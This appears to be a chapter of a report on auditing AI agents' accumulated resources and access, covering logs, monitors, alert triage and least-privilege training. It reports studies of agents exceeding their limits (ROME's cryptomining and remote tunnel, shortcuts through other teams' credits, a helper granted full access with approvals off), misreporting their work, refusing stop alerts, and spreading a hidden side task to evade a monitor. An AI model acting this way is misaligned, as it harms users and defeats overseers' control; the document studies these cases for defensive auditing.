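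A log can also be genuine but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that recorded digital fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the content, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the page. A list of cloud machines can be incomplete in the same way. Cloud companies return long lists in pages, so a script that reads only the first page gets an accurate list with most of the machines missing.

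Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them unnoticed, and they rank an agent's own account as the weakest evidence. Logs under the provider's control rank higher because the agent can't change them, and records witnessed by an outside party rank higher still. The agent's account remains useful as a list of things to check, and it may contain the only explanation for an odd item.

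Asking a second language model to audit the first adds less than it seems to, because models from the same family tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* auditors provide,

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),*

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement. Fortunately, most of a reconciliation consists of matching identifiers, which an ordinary program can do. People and models can then concentrate on explaining the mismatches.

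### Recording the gap behind the mismatch

Alice can delete the extra machine and the nightly job in a minute, but the next agent on her laptop can create both again. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes a lasting record for the underlying problem, which is that the agent has too much access. CVE is the public catalogue of software flaws that manufacturers can usually fix with an update. An update can't fix excessive access when every component works as designed.

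The proposal compares an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent is supposed to do, as shown by instructions, tickets, policies and approved exceptions. Effective authority is what the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, after any enforced limits. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts an action, its status is unknown, and somebody should review it before calling it a violation.

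A gap deserves a record, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability, if it meets four conditions:

1. It persists beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a type of task that the organisation approves or expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or would be too hard to trace afterwards.

Under the fourth condition, poor attribution can qualify by itself, for example when an agent can delete a production database under an engineer's name.

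Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had turned off approval prompts while their agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables that the developers had made there for debugging. The deletions were authorized and harmless, and the company didn't treat them as incidents. But no control distinguished temporary tables from critical ones, and closing the two alerts would not have added one.

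For the shop, a short version of the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Agents on four engineers' laptops, since 1 December |
| Mandate | One-off load tests in the test account |
| Effective authority | Can schedule jobs on the laptop and start machines with no expiry date |
| Evidence | The undeclared machine and the forgotten job from task 4182 |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of developer tools |
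| Required change | Run agents in containers with no access to the laptop's scheduler, and reject machines without an expiry tag |
| Proof of closure | Both actions fail when tried from all four laptops |

The closure rule is the best part of the proposal because it requires someone to try the action and see it fail before the gap counts as closed. A month without forgotten jobs isn't enough evidence, since the same access could still cause a different mistake.

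The evidence for the approach is thin. The developers' case comes from confidential records, and the paper presents the expected benefits, such as shorter exposure and clearer ownership, as hypotheses for others to test. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which makes security tools for coding agents. Teams must also judge what counts as "consequential", because opening a record for every unused permission would soon make the list too long to read.

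### Agents that nobody uses

An agent can hold access long after its last task. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% used non-expiring keys embedded in their settings.

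Arrakis has a commercial interest in these numbers, and Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) appeared as a press release. Arrakis's customers aren't a random sample, and a few large ones could account for most of the agents. Many of the agents were connected to services such as marketing platforms, so the percentages may not apply to coding and operations agents.

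Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, so an agent whose runs went unrecorded would look idle. The 60-day figure also includes agents that run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure is more persuasive because a quarterly agent should have run at least once in that time. But it must depend on run records from before the 12-week study, and Pogorelec doesn't say how complete those were.

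Even a correct figure wouldn't show that 44% of the agents were unnecessary. A company might keep an agent to restore its systems after a disaster and never have to run it. An owner can check whether an agent is still needed by comparing its last run with its schedule and asking its supervisor. If nobody replies, the owner can suspend the agent's credentials first and delete the agent later.

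## Telling ordinary growth from worrying accumulation in logs

An undeclared machine or a forgotten job is excess, but an auditor can't tell from a single case whether to worry. Tracking how many machines, keys and jobs the agents hold, and investigating when the number rises, isn't a reliable test either. An agent can rent a huge amount for an ordinary reason, as the DN42 agent did for the scan its operator wanted, or do something much more alarming with machines that somebody else has already rented.

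### Mining on machines that were already there

An Alibaba-affiliated team trained ROME, a language model, to do programming work as an agent. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in sandboxes, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a burst of security violations from the training servers that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

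The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or a break-in. This was sensible because intruders often use hijacked cloud systems for mining. Fadilpašić (2026) reports one such campaign in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*. A malicious add-on is another possibility. Chang (2026) reports in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* that China's cybersecurity watchdog has warned that some agent add-ons trick users into running mining software.

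But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the agent's activity and found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic. It had turned GPUs, the chips used for training, over to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. No task prompt had asked for either, and the tasks didn't need them.

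A match in time between an alert and an agent's activity is good evidence only if it is unlikely to happen by chance. If one agent runs code for 10% of the day, three unrelated alerts have a one in a thousand chance of all falling within those periods. But the ROME team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so some agent is nearly always running code. The analyst therefore has to match each alert to a particular sandbox and find a command there that explains the traffic.

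The team says it found such commands, but doesn't say how many alerts it matched or how many episodes passed without one. It also doesn't report the number of GPUs, the hours of mining or the cost. The case shows that this can happen, but not how often. The team blames reinforcement learning, but describes no experiment to test this.

The firewall revealed the mining because it recorded where the traffic was going. A count of rented machines would not have revealed it, because the GPUs were already on the list and were supposed to be busy.

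Counts become more useful when we divide them by the amount of work. In this invented example, a shop runs more load tests as a sale approaches:

| Month | Load tests | Machines started | Still running a day after their test | Leftovers per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 100 | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| November | 300 | 900 | 6 | 2 |
| December | 300 | 900 | 45 | 15 |

A chart of machines started would jump in November, when nothing is wrong, and stay flat in December, when the agents start leaving machines behind. The last column distinguishes November's growth from December's accumulation, though it would not have shown the ROME mining either.

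### Six signs and their innocent explanations

An auditor can look for six signs of worrying accumulation, but each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Example from the load test | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to the task | A second database that the test never contacts | The agent misread the request, or the harness attached the wrong task number | Whether any step in the trace uses the database |
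| Persistence after completion | A machine still running the next day | A crash interrupted the cleanup | Whether anything tried to delete it |
| Reach beyond the task | An order token that can also issue refunds | The shop's system offers no narrower token | Whether a narrower token existed and the agent tried it |
| Reuse for another purpose | A test machine sending traffic to an unfamiliar address | A colleague borrowed the machine | Which session started the program |
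| Reacquisition after removal | Alice deletes the nightly job, and it is back on Tuesday | A template automatically restores whatever is missing | Which program recreated the job, and whether the agent knew Alice had deleted it |
| Omission from reports | A report that lists three of four machines | The agent never received the fourth identifier | Whether the identifier appears in the trace before the report |

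Persistence is the weakest of these signs by itself, because faulty cleanup code can cause it, as in Amazon's training system. Reacquisition is a much stronger sign if the agent knew that a person had removed the item on purpose, because forgetfulness can't explain it. Omission of a machine from the agent's report is also more serious if the agent used that machine ten minutes before writing it. In both cases, the auditor needs the trace to learn what the agent knew.

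Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that somebody planted in a file or web page, or have a goal of its own. In its original account of auto mode, Anthropic said it wasn't seeing the last of these in practice. All four can produce the same log entry. A system can block the action whatever the reason, but the person who investigates afterwards needs to know the reason to choose the right fix. If the agent mistook a shared machine for its own, a clearer label may be enough. If somebody planted instructions, the investigator has to find them and replace any keys the agent could read.

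### Searching 2,800 tasks for power-seeking

Azarm and colleagues measured how often agents take more than a task requires without being told to. Their benchmark, SysAdmin, gives a model control of a Linux machine and ten administration tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. All ten take place in one conversation, so an agent could build something up from task to task. Each task can be done adequately in an ordinary way, but also gives the agent a chance to take more than it needs. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for viewing logs could also give itself unlimited administrator rights.

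Seven models completed ten of these series under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Depending on the condition, the instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither.

One of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged all the records, including its own. It looked for five categories of behaviour:

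- self-preservation
- increasing autonomy
- resource acquisition
- modification of the environment
- strategic concealment

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Two human reviewers upheld 40 of these and rejected 11. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated rate was 0% for Grok 4 Fast, 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.28% and 1.54% for the other five models. The threat of termination alone didn't raise the rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with it and 2% with neither addition.

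Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate came partly from confusion. The instructions showed the names of all ten tasks, and the model often treated this list as permission to start the next task, guessing from its name what it required. In one run, it finished summarising some logs, then installed two packages and wrote a script for a "data processing pipeline" that nobody had described to it. The judge flagged this as modifying the environment. Azarm and colleagues think some of these flags reflect hallucination, and say that a separate category for it would have lowered Gemini's score. The packages were still excess, but clarifying the task list would probably prevent such installs more effectively than looking for hidden motives.

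A refusal to stop can be just as ambiguous. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts. It argued that someone was impersonating the operators, because the alerts arrived as user messages. It was wrong, since the alerts contained the correct code, but its stated reason was a security precaution. The researchers counted these refusals separately from power-seeking.

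The share of tasks the judge flagged rose with their length, from 1.0% of those that took five turns or fewer to 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. This trend held after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, although only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed it clearly on their own. A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something the judge will flag, so the rise may not mean that frustrated agents grab more power. If the short tasks averaged three turns, the same rate per turn would produce flags in about 6% of tasks that took 18 turns. An auditor comparing sessions should therefore count suspicious actions per turn as well as per session.

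SysAdmin has two other limitations that matter for reading logs:

**Nobody reviewed most of the unflagged tasks.** The reviewers agreed that all 51 tasks in a random sample of unflagged tasks were harmless, then checked more and found no misses. They assumed that the rest of the 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless too. The paper doesn't report how many they checked in total. When a random sample of *n* tasks contains no misses, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 51, that is 5.9%, or roughly 160 missed cases, four times the 40 the reviewers confirmed. They would have needed a random sample of about 200 with no misses to lower that limit to 40.

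Azarm and colleagues adjusted the benchmark's judge not to flag an unneeded use of `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, if administrators commonly use it that way. This avoids many pointless alerts, but an unneeded `sudo` violates least privilege however common it is. The benchmark's results therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents use excessive permissions.

A low score can also come from giving up early rather than from restraint. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up on a difficult task after four or five turns, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

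### Shortcuts for the sake of the task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies when an agent will take a useful shortcut, usually one that breaks the rules, instead of following the official procedure. In one of its seven tasks, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the agent can submit a GPU job through somebody else's account, disable the control that is about to shut down a training run, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

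Ten models tried eight versions of each of seven tasks three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Ordinary software checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so most of the scoring didn't depend on a model's judgement. The researchers counted 86 shortcuts (5.1% of runs), including two that they added after reading the records. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Three of the tasks accounted for 73 of the shortcuts.

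The eight versions show what made a shortcut more likely:

| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Add an existential threat to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the agent how much was at stake made no difference. The figures imply that about 18 of the 86 shortcuts came from versions where the rules permitted them, so 5.1% isn't a rate of rule-breaking.

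The first sign is that an acquisition has no link to the task, but these results make the presence of a link less reassuring. Three models reviewed the records of all 86 cases and found that 83 were shortcuts towards the assigned goal. In 78 of those, the agent's own text connected the shortcut to the task. An auditor who cleared every acquisition with a link to its task would therefore have cleared nearly all of them. Reach is a better test here, because the credits and accounts belonged to other people.

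The agent tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases. A good place to look in a log is therefore just after an error or a refusal. Agents in the tool-choice experiments also tended to switch to more powerful tools at that point.

The models' final reports were sometimes wrong about what had happened. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the cost controls, then wrote that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that such mismatches don't by themselves prove deliberate deception.

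Checking only the final state can also miss a shortcut. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes switched on a maintenance override, finished a deployment it should have paused, and then switched the override off. The final setting looked correct, so a reviewer would need a record of each change to see what the agent had done.

People still need to read the cases that even strict software checks flag. In two of the three doubtful cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure. The detector had apparently misclassified commands that read a file as attempts to write one, because they contained a word associated with writing.

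The same follow-up tested three remedies on the two Gemini models, using three tasks with the official procedure blocked. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder, an explicit rule and an official way to report being blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. The reporting option is particularly useful for an auditor because 14 of its 18 runs ended with an accepted report of the obstacle.

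None of this shows why an agent takes a shortcut. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six of the features, such as whether misbehaviour would achieve anything, should matter to an agent planning strategically. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups predicted unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. An action that looks like part of a plan may therefore result as much from the wording of the instructions as from planning.

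Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against circular analysis. Their first environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to alter them until some appeared. If researchers tune an environment until a model misbehaves and then change one detail, the misbehaviour will often decline whatever the detail was. An auditor can make the same mistake by writing a detection rule to fit one strange week of logs and then testing it on that week. The rule needs testing on logs the auditor hadn't seen when writing it.

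### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Worrying accumulation appears to be rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless sessions. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 agent sessions are worrying, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will produce 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be true.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

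*b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f],*

where *b* is the share of sessions that are worrying, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. A detector that caught every worrying session would raise the share only from 8% to 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch for intruders, and concluded that false alarms were what limited them.

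This problem can go unnoticed on a benchmark that has a much larger share of bad sessions than real life does. If half of the 10,000 sessions were worrying, the same detector would produce 4,500 true alerts and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids F1, a popular score that depends on how common bad cases are. It instead reports how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless sessions. This compares monitors more fairly, but a 10% false alarm rate would give this company 999 false alerts, so a team would need a much stricter setting for everyday use.

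Combining several signs can help identify worrying sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 is worrying, and a sign appears in 60% of worrying sessions and 3% of ordinary ones, or 20 times as often. Finding that sign raises the probability that a session is worrying to about 2%. Two equally strong, independent signs raise it to 29%, and three to 89%.

The signs are often not independent, though. In the audited load test, one lost reply explains both why the extra machine persisted and why the agent's report omitted it. An auditor who treated these as two independent signs would have been far too suspicious. Before adding up the signs, the auditor should check whether one ordinary fault could have produced them all.

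### Reviewing alerts in stages

A company can keep a sensitive detector without giving all of its alerts to a person. For the 10,000 sessions, the review could work like this:

1. A program scans every session for the six signs and flags 109, of which 9 are worrying.
2. A slower check compares each flagged session with the task contract, the inventory and any scheduled maintenance. Suppose it clears 90 of the 100 harmless sessions but also wrongly clears one worrying session.
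3. A person reviews the remaining 18, of which 8 are worrying.

At 20 minutes a case, the person spends six hours on the review instead of 36. The price is one more missed session.

Anthropic's auto mode faces the same trade-off when reviewing individual actions. Its fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the actions it flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If those rates applied to the 10,000 sessions, adding the second check would reduce false alerts from about 850 to about 40 and true alerts from about nine to about eight. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions.

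The second stage should use evidence that the first one didn't have. A record of approved maintenance, for example, can explain an item that looked suspicious in the log.

Teams can review log entries in order of severity. When Anthropic studied sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scored 10. A team could use a similar scale to review a new administrator key before an idle test machine.

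*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an alert include what is at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide by itself. For the load test, the question might be "Did you want this test to run again tonight?" Alice can answer this question much faster than she can interpret a page of log entries.

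Reviewers who check only alerts can learn how many are false, but they will miss worrying sessions that never triggered one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore also recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases. This also helps reviewers remember what ordinary behaviour looks like, which they may forget if they see only anomalies.

Random sampling is a slow way to find something rare. In the example, the first stage misses one worrying session among 9,891 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that guides reviewers towards unusual patterns of behaviour without a list of what to look for. In three tests, it led them to a confirmed problem within the first four actions they read, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. But a sample chosen for being unusual can't show how common a problem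 is. To estimate its detection rate, a team could plant harmless imitations of worrying sessions in the logs and count how many the detector flags.

### Growth spread over many agents

A limit on each agent doesn't cap the total they hold. Under the load-test default, an agent can rent up to six machines without asking a person. If 50 agents each leave one machine running, every agent is far below its limit, but the shop pays $480 a day for machines nobody needs. Access can add up in the same way. If 50 agents each hold a key to a single folder, those keys together might open the entire customer archive.

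Small steps can escape a detector for a similar reason. Pramod and colleagues built test sessions in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and found that all of their monitors were poor at identifying where the harm began. They also cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. A monitor that kept a running record of suspicious build-up exposed the agent, but showing the monitor more history did not. A running record is also a good way to track an agent's footprint, whether or not anyone intends the growth.

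The record should add up leftovers across all agents. Suppose 2% of tasks normally leave something behind. In a month with 1,000 tasks, the company should expect about 20 leftovers, and chance would rarely move the total by more than nine, so 40 would clearly need an explanation. But if 50 agents share the work equally, that increase raises each agent's expected number only from 0.4 to 0.8, which nobody looking at one agent would notice.

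The explanation may still be innocent. If somebody accidentally removes the expiry tag from a shared template, every agent that uses it will start leaving machines behind on the same day. The auditor should group the leftovers by template, harness version and model before suspecting the agents of working together. Grouping the leftovers by what they can reach, or where they send traffic, could reveal a shared purpose that the first groupings would not show.

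Delegation can also hide the total. When one agent gives work to another, the second receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorized. Anthropic checks the instruction when the work is delegated, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it. The harness should also pass on the original task number, so that all the machines and keys count towards the task the person requested.

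Reacquisition is especially easy to miss when several agents share the work. Suppose Alice deletes the nightly test and a different agent creates it again the next day. Each agent has created the job only once, and neither has ignored a deletion it knew about. If the inventory records that Alice removed the job and doesn't want it back, the harness can refuse the second agent's request and show it the reason. If an agent then creates the job under another name, the auditor has much more reason to worry.

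## Training agents to take less and to clean up

Developers already use reinforcement learning to make agents better at finishing tasks, and they could also use it to teach agents to take less and clean up afterwards. What an agent learns depends on the reward, the score that software gives each attempt.

### Why rewarding success doesn't teach cleanup

One common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. In its standard form, each attempt gets an advantage:

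*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.*

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

Suppose an agent runs eight load tests, and all succeed, but four leave machines running. If a finished test earns 1 and a failed test earns 0, every attempt earns 1 and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing about whether to shut the machines down. If the developer adds a small penalty for long attempts, the agent learns not to clean up, because shutting down machines takes extra steps. The training system usually destroys the sandbox after each attempt, so leftover machines don't cause the agent problems later.

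This matters because success and cleanup often come apart, as they did in the infrastructure benchmark by Gao and colleagues. A reward for a small footprint would have to measure several things that a functional check leaves out:

- what still exists when the agent stops, including scheduled jobs that haven't run yet
- what each credential the agent used, or tried to use, could reach
- which of these things the task needed
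- whether anything belonging to somebody else has disappeared

Training would still have to measure whether the agent completes its task, since an agent that does nothing also has no resources to clean up. The measurements also have to come from the environment rather than the agent's own report.

An agent that never cleans up by chance can't learn to do so from a reward, however well the reward measures cleanup. *RLVP*, a 2026 paper on rewards for partial progress, gives an example from software repair. The researchers considered rewarding a model for each hidden test it fixed, but the model fixed none in 156 attempts. Every attempt would have earned the same partial reward, so training would have had no better attempts to reinforce. The paper recommends checking for this with a handful of attempts before training.

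Cleanup can be just as rare. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, agents closed the incident in one of 54 attempts. At that rate, only about 14% of groups of eight attempts would include one that cleaned up, and the rest would provide no training signal for it. The developer can address this by first showing the model examples of the right behaviour.

### Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning

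Yang and colleagues used this approach to train models to avoid needlessly powerful tools. They wrote new scenarios in the style of ToolPrivBench, their benchmark for tool choice, and trained three small Qwen3 models in two stages.

In the first stage, each model learned to imitate 1,994 demonstrations written by a much larger model. The demonstrations included reasoning about what each tool could access and whether an error was temporary. In the second stage, the models practised on 1,199 other requests with GRPO, making eight attempts at each. As in the benchmark, ordinary tools failed on the first try and worked on the second. The main part of the reward had four levels:

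| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task using only ordinary tools | 1 |
| Tried every ordinary tool before using a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Anything else that avoided a premature use of a powerful tool, such as giving up | 0.1 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | −1 |

A smaller adjustment discouraged long or inefficient attempts.

For Qwen3-8B, training reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9% of scenarios to 27.0%. The table shows the rates after training for all three models, along with their before-and-after scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and tool selection (MetaTool).

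| Model | Unnecessary use after training | MMLU | GSM8K | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.7% | 78.0 → 77.4 | 95.2 → 93.3 | 79.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 81.6 → 81.3 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 79.4 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18.9% | 80.3 → 79.6 | 95.8 → 95.2 | 67.5 → 65.8 |

General ability fell only slightly, and the largest drop was 3.3 points, for Qwen3-4B on tool selection. Instructing the models to follow least privilege also helped, but less than training did, and the effect weakened as ordinary tools kept failing.

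The demonstrations were essential. When Yang and colleagues skipped them and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking by reinforcement learning alone, its reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there. They suspect the untrained model struggled even to produce valid tool calls, so few of its attempts earned a reward it could learn from.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. The training scenarios and the benchmark used the same pattern of errors, so the models may partly have learned that a second try always works. The reward also ranks giving up above using a powerful tool early, whatever the circumstances. That's reasonable for correcting the date on an article, one of the benchmark's tasks, but an operations agent trained this way might give up in an emergency that justified using the tool.

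### Why learning to refuse didn't help

Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training already makes agents more careful with powerful tools. They used AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests.

It worked well for its own purpose. On a test of harmful tasks, Ministral-8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 79.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 21.6% to 85.8%. But unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen.

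This makes sense because the benchmark contains no tasks that an agent should refuse. In one scenario, the user asks for a higher request limit on a test server. The request is harmless and the agent may use any of the six tools, but Qwen3-4B immediately chose an administrator override that skips the usual checks. Refusal training teaches an agent which tasks to turn down, but this agent needed to learn how to do an acceptable one. Yang and colleagues tried only one refusal method on two small models, so other methods might carry over better.

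### Rewarding restraint across a whole task

Every tool in Yang and colleagues' scenarios can do the job alone. Real tasks often need several tools, and some need powerful ones. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, addressed this by giving every training task an "envelope", the most authority that the task justifies. It covers six kinds of authority:

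- changing data or files
- running code
- reaching outside services
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide area
- leaving something in place after the operation

A program between the model and its tools rates every action from 0 to 1 on each of these. It does so before the action runs and again from the observed effects, and keeps the higher rating. For each kind of authority, the excess is

*max(highest rating during the task − rating the task needs, 0).*

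If a task justifies a rating of 0.3 for changing files and the agent reaches 0.8, its excess is 0.5. Staying at 0.1 earns no bonus. An action counts even if the system blocks it, so the agent can't learn that blocked attempts carry no penalty.

The reward gives 0.60 for success, 0.20 for gathering enough evidence and 0.10 for correctly handing a problem to a person. It subtracts 0.20 times a penalty based on the excess and 0.75 times the severity of any blocked actions, with smaller deductions for faults such as repeated or malformed calls. If the excess penalty is 1, an agent that succeeds with enough evidence still scores 0.60, while one that gathers enough evidence and gives up scores 0.20. Yang and colleagues use the opposite order, ranking giving up above finishing with too much power.

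Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts that succeeded without excess rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, mostly because the model finished more tasks. Overall success rose from about 69% to 99%. The share of successful attempts that involved excess is a better measure of restraint, and it also improved greatly, falling from 6.6% to 0.8%.

These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%. The best run's model also succeeded without excess in all 1,020 attempts at kinds of task it hadn't practised, compared with 689 before training. However, these tasks used the same interface as the training tasks.

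The improvement didn't carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. With an instruction to follow least privilege, the rate was 41.2% for the untrained model and 37.9% for the trained one. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half in the style of ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. An owner should therefore keep the instruction after training the model, especially for tasks unlike those it was trained on.

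The excess formula gives agents no incentive to clean up. Because it keeps the highest rating reached during a task, deleting an item later doesn't reduce the penalty for creating it, and leaving fifty machines behind can score the same as leaving one. Tu and Tu also check the final state of some tasks, and a similar check could supply that incentive. But neither they nor Yang and colleagues report training an agent to shut down machines, revoke keys and remove jobs when it finishes.

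### What AI companies have reported

OpenAI's earlier coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead to a dangerous deletion. According to the card, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the agent for leaving them alone. Cleanup training would suit a similar exercise, in which a simulated colleague starts her own machine halfway through a load test.

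A later model shows progress on overreach, but also how specific that progress can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training penalised cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests:

- In simulated office work, without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%.
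- After a warning or an access error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%.
- When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34.

Flags for credential searches became more common, though. One of the serious cases closely resembles the load-test agent's nightly job. A user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks and merge the results. Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. The user had not asked for that much access.

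A comparison between two models can't show how much of the change came from penalising unauthorized actions, because OpenAI changed many other parts of the training.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that the model was aware these actions were out of bounds, so explaining the rule more clearly probably wouldn't prevent such cases.

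### Older penalties for side effects

Researchers were working on a general version of this problem before language-model agents became common. They wanted to penalise unnecessary changes without listing every possible one. Krakovna and colleagues write the reward at each step as

*task reward − β × d,*

where *d* measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and *β* (beta) sets how much that distance matters.

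Their preferred measure, relative reachability, depends on what the agent can still bring about. Let *R(x; y)* be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, gets smaller as the journey takes more steps, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Then

*d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).*

Suppose there are ten possible states, all easy to reach, and deleting a database puts four of them permanently out of reach. If the other six are unaffected, *d* is about 0.4. Breaking a hundred things gives a higher *d* than breaking one, whereas simpler measures didn't capture that difference because they were based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline.

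The *max* in this formula ignores gains. An agent that picks up an administrator key can reach more states than before, so the key adds nothing to the penalty. This is a serious flaw for limiting footprints, because most of what an agent acquires increases what it can do.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that counts gains too. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

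*penalty = sum over extra goals i of |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, nothing)|*

*adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale.*

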